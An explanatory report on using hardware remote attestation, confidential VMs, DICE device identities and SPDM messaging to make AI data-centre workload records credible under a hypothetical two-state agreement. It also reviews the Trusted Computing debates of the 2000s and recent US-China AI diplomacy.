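# Hardware remote attestation as the basis for AI workload records in international agreements

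## What a workload record has to prove, and how attestation helps

In remote attestation, a computer chip signs a statement identifying itself and the software it started with, so that someone far away can check both. Companies already use it to assure customers that nobody at a data center can read their data. Researchers in AI governance have proposed also using it to make an AI data center's records believable to a foreign government that has good reason to doubt them.

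In this example, two rival states have agreed to restrict automated AI research, meaning the use of AI systems to design and train their own successors. One of them, the inspected party, runs a data center with 10,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation. It has declared the site under the agreement and claims that the site does only inference, which means running finished models to answer requests, and no training. Every day it sends a log to the other state, the inspecting party (an international body could also fill this role). Each entry in the log is a workload record, which lists what ran, when, on which chips and with which software. The site's size and the inference claim come from an example in Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026). A typical record in that example is a claim that a server used model M to produce outputs Y from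 data X at a certain time.

What should the inspecting party make of such a log?

### Why an ordinary signed log fails

Cryptographic hashes already give the log some protection. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing one letter of the file changes the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string under a sound modern hash function. The inspected party can therefore commit itself to its models and data by putting their hashes in the records, while keeping the originals secret. It can also chain the entries together so that a single hash, the log head, commits it to all of them. Once it has sent Monday's log head abroad, it cannot change Monday's entries later without being detected.

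A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the secret key signs with it, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that somebody with the secret key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the information in them is true.

The inspected party owns the machines, administers the operating system, holds the secret key and controls the logging program. Suppose it spends a weekend training a forbidden model on 2,000 of its GPUs. It can change the program to record "inference, model M" for those hours, or to record nothing, and then sign the log with the proper key. Every hash will match and every signature will be valid, because the hash chain protects entries only after the program has written them and can't reveal that they were false from the start.

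### Putting the key out of the operator's reach

The remedy is to keep the signing key and the logging program where the machine's owner cannot reach them. A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. The form that matters most here is the confidential virtual machine (confidential VM). A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer. A program called the hypervisor runs several on one server and can normally read the memory of each. Recent AMD and Intel server processors support confidential VMs, in which the processor encrypts the memory with a key that it generates and keeps in registers no software can access. The hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time, but it can read the VM's memory only in encrypted form. It can still detect which parts of memory the VM uses and when,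 and attackers have used this general kind of side information to extract secrets.

Isolation protects a logging program that falsifies records just as well as one that keeps them accurately, so the inspecting party also has to learn what the isolated environment contains. The hardware therefore computes a hash, called a measurement, of a piece of code or configuration before the machine uses it. The chip can then sign the measurement with an attestation key and report it.

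A foreign state needs a reason to believe that the attestation key sits in a real chip. The manufacturer fuses a long-lived secret, the device identity key, into each chip and signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine device. The identity key then certifies the attestation key. The state can check each link in this certificate chain knowing only the manufacturer's top-level public key. Without the chain, as Gloria Z remarks, "all we know is that some key signed the hash". Data-center GPUs such as Nvidia's H100 have their own identity and certificate chain, because a GPU's memory lies outside the CPU's control.

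### One attestation exchange

The inspecting party uses a verifier, which is software or a service that checks attestation evidence and reports the result. The IETF, which writes many internet standards, has defined the formal roles and messages, but the exchange can be summarized in five steps.

1. Challenge. The verifier picks a fresh random number, the nonce, and sends it to the confidential VM at the data center with a request for an attestation report.
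2. Measurement. The processor retrieves the measurement that it took when the confidential VM launched. This covers the initial contents of memory, including the first code to run.
3. Signature. The processor puts the measurement, the version of its own firmware and the nonce into a report, together with a hash of the public key that the logging program will use. It signs the whole with the attestation key.
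4. Comparison. The verifier checks the signature, the certificate chain and the nonce. It then compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that approved firmware and software should produce. Someone must have worked these out beforehand, ideally from source code that both states have examined.
5. Decision. The verifier accepts or rejects the report under rules that the inspecting party has set, for example that a firmware version with a known flaw no longer counts. After an acceptance the inspecting party can start to trust signatures made with that logging key.

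The program creates the logging key inside the confidential VM, and the private half should never leave it. Because the chip has signed a hash of the public half together with the program's measurement, the program can then sign thousands of records itself, without a new attestation report for each.

Attestation makes a weekend of forbidden training harder to hide. If the inspected party changes the logging program, the measurement changes and the comparison fails. If it replays Friday's report, the nonce is wrong. To hide the training, it has to steal a key from the hardware, find a weakness in the approved software, or run the training somewhere the software does not monitor. A routine firmware update that nobody has yet added to the reference values also makes the comparison fail, so a failed comparison does not prove cheating, and an agreement would need a procedure for telling the two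 apart.

### What a valid report supports

A report that passes all five steps supports four separate claims, and each of them can fail in its own way.

| Claim | What the verifier checks | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| A certified key signed the report | The signature, and a certificate chain up to the manufacturer | Someone extracted the key from a chip, or the manufacturer certified a key that was never in one |
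| This software was loaded | The measurements against the reference values | A setting that changes the program's behavior lay outside the measurement |
| The answer is fresh | The nonce | The report is new, but the measurement dates from launch, and an attacker has altered the running system since |
| This logging key belongs to that software | The hash of the public key inside the signed report | The program let the secret half out, or an attacker read it from protected memory |

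How far these claims hold against a state is in dispute. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) uses the example of an oversight treaty between the United States and China. He thinks confidential computing, the commercial name for this family of techniques, is probably enough to get started. He points to a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic ran mutually inspected code on private data from more than one organization. But he warns that the designers of confidential computing did not have great powers in mind as attackers, and that it might be foolhardy to assume the United States or China would fail if either tried hard to break it.

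Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They note that individual researchers with little money have bypassed leading companies' hardware security several times. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies (a root of trust is the hardware and fixed code that one must assume is correct). They expect mechanisms built into AI chips to have unrepairable flaws unless there is a major effort to prevent this, perhaps including the replacement of millions of chips, though they allow that existing mechanisms may turn out to be secure enough.

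The two assessments differ partly because they assume different adversaries. Harack's favorable verdict covers commercial work of low to medium sensitivity, where the likely attacker is a dishonest employee or a cloud operator cutting corners. In an agreement between two states, the inspected party keeps the chips in its own building for years, has laboratories, and may have some influence over the manufacturer. Gloria Z considers it fairly easy under those conditions to extract keys by tapping the wires between processor and memory. A leak is also more damaging for a log than for a customer's private data, because anyone who reads the logging key out of protected memory can sign false records that the inspecting party cannot distinguish from real ones by their signatures.

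### Whether the records are true, complete and compliant

Even if the hardware is secure, the inspecting party has learned only about a chip, a program and a key, whereas the agreement is about what the data center did. The inspecting party still has to establish three things, which Gloria Z lists as accuracy, completeness and adherence to policy.

A record can be false even if the approved program wrote it and the right key signed it. If the logging program takes its description of each job from a scheduling program outside the confidential VM, the operator can enter "inference, model M" for a different kind of job, and the logger will sign it. Attestation helps with accuracy only to the extent that the measured software observes the work itself. Otherwise, the inspecting party needs a second source. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that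 operators report enough about a workload for a data center trusted by both sides to rerun it and compare the results.

Completeness is harder to prove, because the hypervisor can start a second confidential VM on the same server, with another model and no logging, and the first VM cannot detect it. Gloria Z makes a rough estimate of how much a small omission would matter at the site with 10,000 GPUs. At 10^15 operations per second each, one percent of the site's capacity is 10^17 operations per second. A treaty proposal from MIRI, a research institute that advocates a halt to superintelligence development, sets a strict threshold of 10^24 operations. The hidden one percent would reach it in 10^7 seconds, or a little under four months. Real training runs fall well short of a chip's peak speed, so it would take longer, but not by enough to be reassuring.

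Baker and colleagues separate checking declared uses from ruling out undeclared ones, whether at known data centers or hidden ones. For known sites, they think secure boot, which makes a chip refuse unapproved software at startup, may be able to stop an operator from deleting a record or never making it. Hidden sites need other methods. If the records covered all or nearly all significant work at a site, they could support the stronger conclusion that no significant forbidden workload took place there, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes. That conclusion applies to one data center and depends heavily on the records being at least nearly complete.

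Even a true and complete record may not show whether a site complied with a rule. For example, it may show that an approved model answered a million requests on Tuesday. That is enough to check compliance with a rule about which models the site may run, but not with a rule against automated AI research, because the same model, running on the same software, can write code for a web shop or for training its successor. Baker and colleagues treat choosing technical rules that serve a policy aim as a separate problem, and attestation does not help solve it.

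### The political setting

The two-state case is hypothetical, but people in the industry have begun to ask for the tools it would need. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down now. The blogger thezvi reproduced the text, along with endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The post also quotes one signatory, Dean Ball of OpenAI, who thought the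 United States and China would be enough to begin with.

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI on September 25 and 26, 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both official versions. The United States calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both versions describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

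Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

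None of these announced commitments limits AI research or mentions workload records, and as of late November 2026 no known international agreement in force requires attested logs. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, observed that much of the technology exists only as a patchwork, and that states cannot really make agreements about it without precise standards. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that with a serious effort, states could verify rules on AI development in data centers within a few years. In one scheme they describe, states would install purpose-built verification hardware in the data centers and set up a separate data center that both sides have checked.

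## From the Trusted Computing dispute to confidential cloud services

Remote attestation began on personal computers as a way to show that nobody had tampered with a PC's software. Companies have since changed who attests to whom several times, using attestation both to check customers' machines and to let customers check company servers. Under an AI agreement, a state's machines would have to attest to a rival state, and some objections from the PC era apply more strongly to that case than they did to PCs.

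### A security chip for the PC

In October 1999, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance to develop a common security standard for PCs, which they wanted mainly to encourage business over the internet. They promised in the announcement that the alliance's specification would leave a computer's owner in complete control of the information on it (Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, 1999). Fisher (2003) reported in *Trusted Computing Group Forms* that a successor, the Trusted Computing Group, planned to adopt the alliance's specifications.

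The alliance specified a small chip for the motherboard, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Safford (2002) explained in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* that IBM's version generated and stored secret keys, and that its registers held hashes of the software that had started the PC. The chip could also "seal" data, encrypting it so that it opens only if the registers hold the same hashes as when it was sealed. If a virus has altered the operating system, the hashes differ and the data stays locked.

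At this stage the chip mostly protected the owner's keys and files. To prove anything to an outside party, a PC also needed a certificate for the key built into its TPM. Safford wrote that IBM had never recorded those keys because no customer had asked it to.

In June 2002, Microsoft made public a larger plan called Palladium. A new processor mode would run sensitive programs under a small security kernel, out of reach of the rest of Windows. LaMacchia's *An Overview of Palladium* listed four main features. Three (isolated memory, sealed storage and a protected path from keyboard to screen) defended the user against malicious programs. The fourth was remote attestation, in much the same form that chips use today.

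### The owner as the adversary

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003) that trusted computing would move control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote the software on it. In his example, Disney's server requires a PC to prove that it is running an approved player before sending it a film, and the player can then charge for every viewing. He also expected lock-in, since a law firm holding protected documents from a thousand clients might need permission from each of them before it could leave Microsoft Office. Owners could switch the system off, but they would lose access to everything that depended on it, and he thought that loss might be intolerable by 2008.

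Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called Trusted Computing "treacherous computing". In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, he defends the owner's ability to lie. He argues that people under an oppressive power need some way to disguise what they are doing, and that remote attestation would force their computers to report on them truthfully. In *What Does It Mean for Your Computer to Be Loyal?*, he includes rejecting remote attestation in his definition of a loyal computer.

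In *Trusted Computing*, Seth Schoen (2003) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, made a narrower complaint. He welcomed most of the new hardware and agreed that attestation could expose a virus, but objected that the design treated an owner who deliberately changed her software exactly like an intruder. Some banks at the time claimed to require Microsoft's browser. Customers got around this by having another browser identify itself as Microsoft's, which attestation would allow the bank to detect.

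### Owner override

In *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, Schoen proposed a fix that would let an owner who was physically present at the machine make the TPM sign an attestation with register values of her choice instead of the real ones. A virus could not do this, so attestation would still reveal changes made without the owner's knowledge, but nobody else could use it to police her. Schoen acknowledged that Owner Override would also prevent some developers from doing what they wanted, which was to trust a remote computer while distrusting its owner, for instance to stop cheating in online games or in distributed computing projects.

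The unsigned blog post *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003) compared EFF's proposal to fixing digital certificates by letting anyone forge them, and said EFF might as well ask for attestation to be removed. The post blamed sealed storage more than attestation for lock-in, and argued that companies would offer new services once they could protect their data.

Bechtold (2003), in *Owner Override*, was more sympathetic to EFF but pointed out that an override would disable every service that must account for malicious users. He suggested regulating the recipient instead, so that a company could receive true measurements but act on them only for security reasons, not to shut out a competitor. He admitted that a company might easily pass off a commercial motive as a security concern.

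Answering the critics from the engineering side, Safford wrote that condemning the TPM because it could support copy protection was like banning encryption because terrorists use it. He also corrected Anderson's claims that the chip controlled what the PC ran and contained a list of banned serial numbers. In his revised text of August 2003, Anderson described the current chip as a passive monitor. Safford's most important point for an AI agreement was that the designers had meant the chip to resist attacks by outsiders, not by its owner. He called resisting the owner a much harder problem.

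Schoen and his critics were mostly right, but about different cases. An override does little harm when the owner and the recipient of an attestation want the same thing, but if they are opponents, the recipient can't rely on the attestation. The member companies resisted the idea of an override, and TPMs never included one.

By 2015 Stallman had concluded that the TPM had failed completely as a tool for copy protection, and he no longer considered it dangerous. He reversed his view in 2022 because the newer TPM 2.0 supports remote attestation properly. He also pointed to Android phones, where Google's attestation service already prevents some banking apps from running on modified versions of the operating system.

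### Hiding which chip signed

Critics also objected on privacy grounds, because a chip that signs with one permanent key identifies its owner to any website that requests a signature. The privacy group EPIC compared Palladium's unique identifiers with the serial number in Intel's Pentium III, which had caused a public outcry. LaMacchia's slides presented Microsoft's answer, a market in pseudonyms. A PC would show its permanent key once to a certifying company and receive a certificate for a temporary key that did not mention the permanent one. But the company would know which machine each pseudonym belonged to and could reveal it to others.

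In 2004 Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published direct anonymous attestation, a two-stage scheme that removes the need to trust the certifier. The Trusted Computing Group put it into the TPM specification.

1. Joining. The TPM picks a secret number *f*. An issuer, such as the manufacturer, checks that the TPM is genuine and signs *f* without seeing it.
2. Signing. When a website asks for an attestation, the TPM proves that it knows some number carrying the issuer's signature, and reveals neither the number nor the signature. (This is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and discloses nothing else.) The proof vouches for a temporary key, and the temporary key signs the software hashes.

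Even if the issuer and the website pool their records, they cannot work out which TPM signed.

With each proof, the TPM also sends a value *N* = *ζ^f*, where *f* is its secret, in a mathematical group where nobody knows a practical way to recover *f* from *N*. If the TPM chooses *ζ* at random each time, nobody can link its attestations to one another. If the website derives *ζ* from its own name, the TPM always sends that site the same *N*, which works as a pseudonym at that site only. Once someone publishes an extracted *f*, any website can compute *ζ^f* and reject a TPM that sends the matching value.

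Anonymous attestation hides the machine's identity but does not change the report of what software it is running. A website still learns which browser is running, so it can still exclude a rival's browser. The scheme therefore did not address Anderson and Schoen's concerns about control.

### From desktop to cloud

Intel's SGX, introduced in 2015, resembled Anderson's Disney example. It gave a single application a trusted execution environment, called an enclave, and could attest to the code inside. One use was playing Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on PCs whose owners the film companies distrust. Developers had to divide their programs into protected and unprotected parts, and enclaves at first shared about 128 MB of memory. Few applications outside copy protection used it. In 2021 Intel dropped SGX from new consumer processors but kept it for servers.

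The messaging service Signal had meanwhile used SGX in the opposite direction, to let users verify the company's servers. Signal's servers find which of a user's contacts are on the service by matching them inside an enclave, and the user's phone checks the enclave's attestation before sending any contact data.

Cloud computing created a large market for this second arrangement, since a business that rents a server exposes its data to the provider's hypervisor. AMD and then Intel introduced confidential VMs in the years after SGX. These run ordinary software, which removed the main inconvenience of SGX. Gloria Z notes that Google, Microsoft and Tencent offer them. The customer usually chooses the software and so knows which hash to expect.

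Cloud customers still rely on the provider for much of what they know about its machines and software. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) explains that a provider can check whether a machine came through the proper supply chain and whether its software came from the right repository, but customers can see little of either. Deceiving customers is harder when the chipmaker and the cloud operator are separate companies, because both would have to take part, but cloud companies increasingly make their own chips. The same article acknowledges that an unexplained software hash gives customers little assurance if a state compels the provider to install a compromised version.

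In 2023 Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, a scheme that would again have applied attestation to users' own machines. To help detect bots and fraud, a website could request a signed token from a visitor's browser. A third party, such as the maker of the operating system, would issue the token to vouch for the device and its software. Schoen had described almost the same arrangement twenty years earlier, as his first example of abuse, and Mozilla and the makers of several smaller browsers objected to the proposal on similar grounds.

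The engineers had considered having browsers randomly withhold the token from a small share of requests, which would make it impractical for any site to turn away visitors without one. This resembled an owner override, except that the owner would not choose when the token was withheld. Google abandoned the proposal that November and kept only a narrower version for media embedded in Android apps.

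### Private AI services

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, and Meta (for WhatsApp) and Google followed with similar services in 2025. When a request is too demanding for a phone, these services send it to a data center, and each company promises that it cannot read the request. Gloria Z wrote in June 2026 that the three services, along with one from a smaller company called Tinfoil, were already in production and followed a common pattern. In this pattern, the phone checks the server's attestation and then opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected environment.

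A matching hash shows that the server is running the software the company said it would run, but the user did not write that software, and it might still keep a copy of every message. Apple therefore publishes each production build in a public log, and its devices will not communicate with a server whose measurements are not in that log. Apple also gives researchers a virtual copy of the environment to examine. Outside auditors have examined WhatsApp's system.

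Other companies have adopted similar designs. Confer, a chatbot service from Signal's founder Moxie Marlinspike, does all its processing inside a trusted execution environment. In March 2026 Nvidia published a reference design for data centers in which a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stay encrypted until the hardware passes attestation. Nvidia's design protects the model's developer against an untrusted data center operator.

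Gloria Z sees an opportunity for AI governance in confidential cloud services. A treaty auditor would make much the same checks as a phone does when it opens a session. The companies also have commercial reasons to solve several of the hard problems, such as running a model too large for one protected environment, or letting outsiders inspect software without revealing trade secrets. On this view, governments could add a checklist to existing systems rather than force companies to build new ones.

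### When the operator is under inspection

Under this plan, customers pay for much of the engineering, but they need less from it than an inspecting party does. A phone needs only one trustworthy server. If a server fails the check, the phone uses another, and what the first was doing does not matter to the user. The inspecting party has to account for every server on the site, including any that fail to attest, which may be the ones it most needs to know about.

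An international agreement also has different secrecy requirements from a cloud service. A cloud customer wants only the answers to leave the protected environment. Under an agreement, the inspecting party wants a true account of the work, and the inspected party wants to reveal nothing beyond that. Memory encryption does not help the inspected party because it is designed to keep secrets from the operator, and the inspected party is the operator. The inspected party has to rely on the logging program to send its rival only the agreed facts.

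An agreement would depend on the use of attestation that Schoen was willing to give up, in which someone trusts a computer but not its owner. If the inspected party could override an attestation, the workload records would be worthless. Anderson himself quoted a milder view of such restrictions from Roger Needham, who had directed Microsoft's research in Europe. Needham thought some applications rightly constrain the user, and gave the example of a car's odometer, which the seller should not be able to wind back. The same reasoning applies to workload records, which the inspected party should not be able to falsify.

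Safford's warning about owner attacks matters more under an international agreement. IBM could leave defenses against them out of its design because a PC's owner had little reason to attack her own keys, but an inspected party that wants to cheat has a strong reason to attack the keys in its own hardware.

The privacy problem is partly reversed here, because the inspecting party wants to know which chips have signed. Otherwise, one chip might sign for a hundred. The inspected party may not want to reveal serial numbers that show what it bought and from whom. Direct anonymous attestation could in principle satisfy both parties. If the whole agreement used one fixed *ζ*, every chip would have a single pseudonym, and the inspecting party could count pseudonyms without learning serial numbers, provided that the issuer had enrolled each chip only once. This would need new work, because today's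 server processors and GPUs generally use ordinary certificates for individual chips.

Consent to attestation seems more meaningful between states than it did for consumers on the web. Schoen doubted that consumers had a real choice, because a person who declined would lose access to services she needed. States negotiate the terms and can demand the same from the other side. Once an agreement is in force, though, refusing would look suspicious. Schoen remarked that a site asking for an attestation would get either the whole truth or "a highly suspicious 'No Comment'". The agreement could also adapt Bechtold's alternative by limiting what the inspecting party may do with the measurements. The weakness he saw would carry over, since a state could reject its rival's firmware on security grounds when it really wanted to slow the rival down.

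At a meeting in Berlin, Anderson imagined a future American president with two red buttons, one to launch missiles at China and one to turn off all the PCs there, and asked which the Chinese would fear more. He admitted he was exaggerating slightly. A state that runs its data centers on foreign chips would have a related fear if its workload records relied on the manufacturer's certificates. The manufacturer could suddenly discredit honest records by withdrawing the certificates, although the machines would keep running. If an agreement also required the chips to stop working without a fresh approval, whoever issued the approvals could shut the machines down by withholding them.

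Schoen also asked how owners can know that the security hardware follows its published design, a question he credited to Ruediger Weiss. Such a chip handles secrets and could leak them in ways that nobody can detect, even inside attestations. Many signature schemes use a fresh random number for each signature, and a maliciously designed chip could choose that number so that the signature reveals a few bits of a secret to anyone who knows how to read them. This was a remote worry for a PC owner in 2003, but under an international agreement the inspected party would be sending signed output from its chips every day to a rival state whose own companies may have made them.

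## The standard roles, device identities and messages

To exchange attestations, two states must agree on who checks whom, where a chip's identity comes from, and which messages the devices send each other. The IETF has defined the roles, the Trusted Computing Group has specified how a chip derives its identity, and the DMTF, an association of computer companies, has defined the messages. These three industry bodies wrote their specifications mainly for companies and their customers. An agreement could reuse most of the engineering, but the two states would still have to make several choices themselves.

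### Who checks whom

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), also known as RFC 9334, named the roles and messages of remote attestation. Its five authors include engineers from Microsoft, Intel and Huawei, so both American and Chinese companies took part in writing it. It specifies no protocol, and the IETF published it for information, not as a standard. Its main roles could fit the two-state case as follows.

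| Role | Task | In the two-state case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed claims about itself, called evidence | The GPUs and confidential VMs at the inspected party's data center |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues an attestation result | Software that the inspecting party runs, or a service that both states accept |
| Relying party | Uses the result to make a decision | The inspecting party, which decides whether to believe the workload records |
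| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's abilities, such as keeping its keys secret | The chip manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | The manufacturer for firmware, and a joint technical team for the logging program |

The endorser is necessary because a chip cannot produce evidence about everything. It can measure its firmware, but it cannot determine whether its circuits leak keys. The root of trust produces no evidence about itself, so the verifier must rely solely on an endorsement of it.

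Birkholz and colleagues separate the rules a verifier applies when it examines evidence from the rules a relying party applies when it reads the result. States could use this division to share a verifier without agreeing on everything. The shared verifier might report that a chip is genuine, runs firmware version 12 and has its debugging functions switched off. Each state could then decide for itself whether version 12 was still good enough.

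### Passports and background checks

Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes for the evidence. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to any relying party that asks, as a traveler shows a passport. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier and receives the result directly, as an employer might call a university to confirm an applicant's degree.

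The AI company Cohere uses both for a service that runs its models inside trusted execution environments. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains that the choice depends on the server's processor. With AMD processors, a program on the customer's computer sends the server a fresh nonce, receives the raw evidence and checks it. With Intel processors, the server sends its evidence to Intel's Trust Authority service and receives a signed token that is valid for a few minutes. The customer's program then checks Intel's signature on the token and confirms that the measurements match the approved policy.

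An inspecting party that distrusts the operator's network should prefer the background check, with a verifier on its own premises. The nonce then comes from the inspecting party's own computer, and the operator can delay or lose the signed answer but not alter it. The operator can't forge a passport either, but it decides when to obtain one and can keep presenting it until it expires. The passport does not reflect later changes to the machine's state or a later decision by the verifier to stop accepting its firmware. The relying party can reduce this weakness by sending a second nonce, which the attester signs when it presents the passport.

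With either model, the operator could forward a challenge to an honest machine elsewhere and present the answer as coming from the machine under inspection. Cohere limits the damage by including an encryption key in the signed evidence, so that only the environment that attested can read the customer's requests. The logging key protects workload records in a similar way, because the operator gains little by forwarding the challenge if only the honest machine can then sign the log.

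Cohere's background check is not fully independent, because the customer's program relies on a service run by Nvidia to compare the GPU's measurements with Nvidia's own reference values. An inspecting party that copied this arrangement would let the manufacturer judge its own chips.

The inspected party has a reason to prefer passports, because a background check sends raw evidence to its rival. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows a device runs weak firmware can target it more effectively. Daily evidence from 10,000 GPUs would give the inspecting party's intelligence services a current list of firmware versions for the whole site.

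One possible compromise is to check the evidence at the data center and send only the result abroad. The draft *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for commercial clouds. The program that checks the evidence runs inside or next to the protected environment, and the raw evidence never leaves. The inspecting party would then have to check that program too, by having it produce its own attestation. Intel already offers similar cryptographic proof that its Trust Authority service ran unmodified code in Intel enclaves. At the inspected party's site, however, the checking program would run on the same kind of hardware whose trustworthiness is in question, and a flaw in that hardware could corrupt both the evidence and the result.

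The parties also have to choose how to show that evidence is recent. Timestamps need a trustworthy clock, which many trusted execution environments lack. A third party could instead broadcast a new number at intervals for every chip to include in its evidence. The verifier then doesn't have to keep track of thousands of nonces, but an operator who controls the network can delay the broadcasts so that old evidence still looks current. Birkholz and colleagues say that transport protections that detect dropped or reordered messages do not stop such delays. The inspecting party can avoid the problem by sending nonces itself, but each report then requires an extra message.

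### Where a chip's identity comes from

Many chips calculate their keys from a fused random secret each time they start, instead of having the device identity key itself fused in, as earlier sections described. The Trusted Computing Group designed the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) to do this in components that have no access to a TPM.

Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) calls the fused secret the unique device secret (UDS). After every reset, the DICE engine runs first. It hashes the first code that the chip is about to run, combines the hash with the UDS, blocks all access to the UDS and starts that code. The code receives the combined value, called the compound device identifier (CDI). The specification allows two formulas:

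CDI₀ = H(UDS ‖ H(code₀))

CDI₀ = HMAC(UDS, H(code₀))

H is a hash function, ‖ joins two strings end to end, and HMAC hashes a message with a secret key. Both formulas are one-way, so code that receives the CDI cannot recover the UDS from it. The HMAC version protects the UDS better.

Firmware usually loads in several layers, and each layer repeats the calculation for the next. Pigweed's *Open Profile for DICE*, a version of the design from a Google software project, explains that the UDS enters only the first calculation. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, a meeting of Linux developers, give the rule for every later layer:

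CDIₙ₊₁ = HMAC(CDIₙ, H(codeₙ₊₁ ‖ configₙ₊₁))

Each layer's secret depends on the previous layer's secret and on a hash of its own code and settings. The layer can use this secret to generate a pair of signing keys. If nothing has changed, the same chip generates the same keys every time it starts.

Suppose the inspected party alters a GPU's main firmware, layer 1, to make it underreport its work. Layer 0 gets a different hash for the altered code, so it calculates a different CDI₁, and layer 1 gets a different key. The altered firmware cannot calculate the old key, because it would need CDI₀, which layer 0 must not reveal to it.

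The verifier can detect the change because each layer signs a certificate that contains the next layer's key and measurement. The chain for the altered GPU still leads back to the manufacturer, but it now contains a measurement that matches no reference value. A change to layer 0 has a larger effect because it changes CDI₀ and every key calculated from it. If the manufacturer's certificate covers one of those keys, the certificate no longer matches the chip's key. In that case, the manufacturer must either issue a new certificate after each legitimate update to layer 0 or put layer 0 in read-only memory.

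Because of the same property, an attacker who has stolen CDI₁ cannot calculate the new CDI₁ after layer 1 receives a security patch. The attacker can still use the old CDI₁ to produce valid signatures for the old version, so the verifier has to stop accepting that version. Patching layer 1 does not help if the attacker has CDI₀, and no firmware update helps if the attacker has the UDS.

DICE measures code only before it runs, which is one of several limits that matter to a suspicious state. An attacker who exploits a bug in the approved layer 0 while it is running gets the real CDI₀ and can use it to calculate the key that the approved layer 1 would have had. If the attacker then gives that key to something else, the certificates will still look valid. Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026) therefore makes trust in each layer depend on every layer before it.

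The DICE engine does not measure itself. On some chips the manufacturer can update the engine, and the update normally leaves the CDI unchanged. The Trusted Computing Group says that customers have to trust the update process. An inspecting party could not detect a malicious engine update from the chip's measurements or keys.

The specification also allows the manufacturer, or even the owner, to know the UDS, depending on how it got into the chip. Anyone who knows it can calculate the chip's keys on an ordinary computer and sign false reports for firmware that no chip is running. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to put attestation keys into devices. The factory can create the key outside the device and copy it in, but must then keep it secret along the whole path. Or the device can create its own key and release only the public half. The factory then has no secret to protect, but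 it must make sure that nobody substitutes their own public key for the manufacturer to certify. The inspecting party would need to know which method the manufacturer used, because a report forged with a copied secret looks the same as a real one.

DICE certificates can include a set of yes-or-no flags, one of which shows whether someone can debug the firmware (debugging tools may let an operator inspect or change a running program). A second set of bits, the mask, shows which flags are meaningful. A debug flag of 0 means "off" only if the matching mask bit is 1. If the mask bit is 0, the debug state is unknown. A verifier that ignored the mask could therefore accept a chip with debugging switched on, even if the certificate was correct.

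### How the devices talk

The DMTF's Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) covers communication between components, such as a processor and a GPU in the same server. A requester sends requests and a responder answers them. In an AI server, the confidential VM can be the requester and the GPU the responder. Their messages pass through hardware and software that the operator controls, so the protocol has to work even if the operator reads or changes them. A full exchange has six stages.

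1. Version and capabilities. The VM asks which versions of SPDM the GPU supports (GET_VERSION) and which optional functions it has (GET_CAPABILITIES).
2. Algorithms. The VM sends a list of the hash and signature algorithms it supports (NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS), and the GPU chooses from it.
3. Certificates. The VM asks for hashes of the GPU's certificate chains (GET_DIGESTS), which lets it skip any it already has. It then downloads the chain it needs (GET_CERTIFICATE).
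4. Challenge. The VM sends a nonce (CHALLENGE). The GPU signs a hash that covers the nonce and the earlier messages, which proves that it holds the private key matching the certificate.
5. Measurements. The VM sends another nonce and requests signed measurements (GET_MEASUREMENTS).
6. Session keys. The two sides exchange temporary public keys (KEY_EXCHANGE), and the GPU signs the exchange. Each side combines its own temporary private key with the other's public key and arrives at the same shared secret, which an eavesdropper cannot calculate. The VM then confirms the exchange (FINISH), and both sides encrypt what follows.

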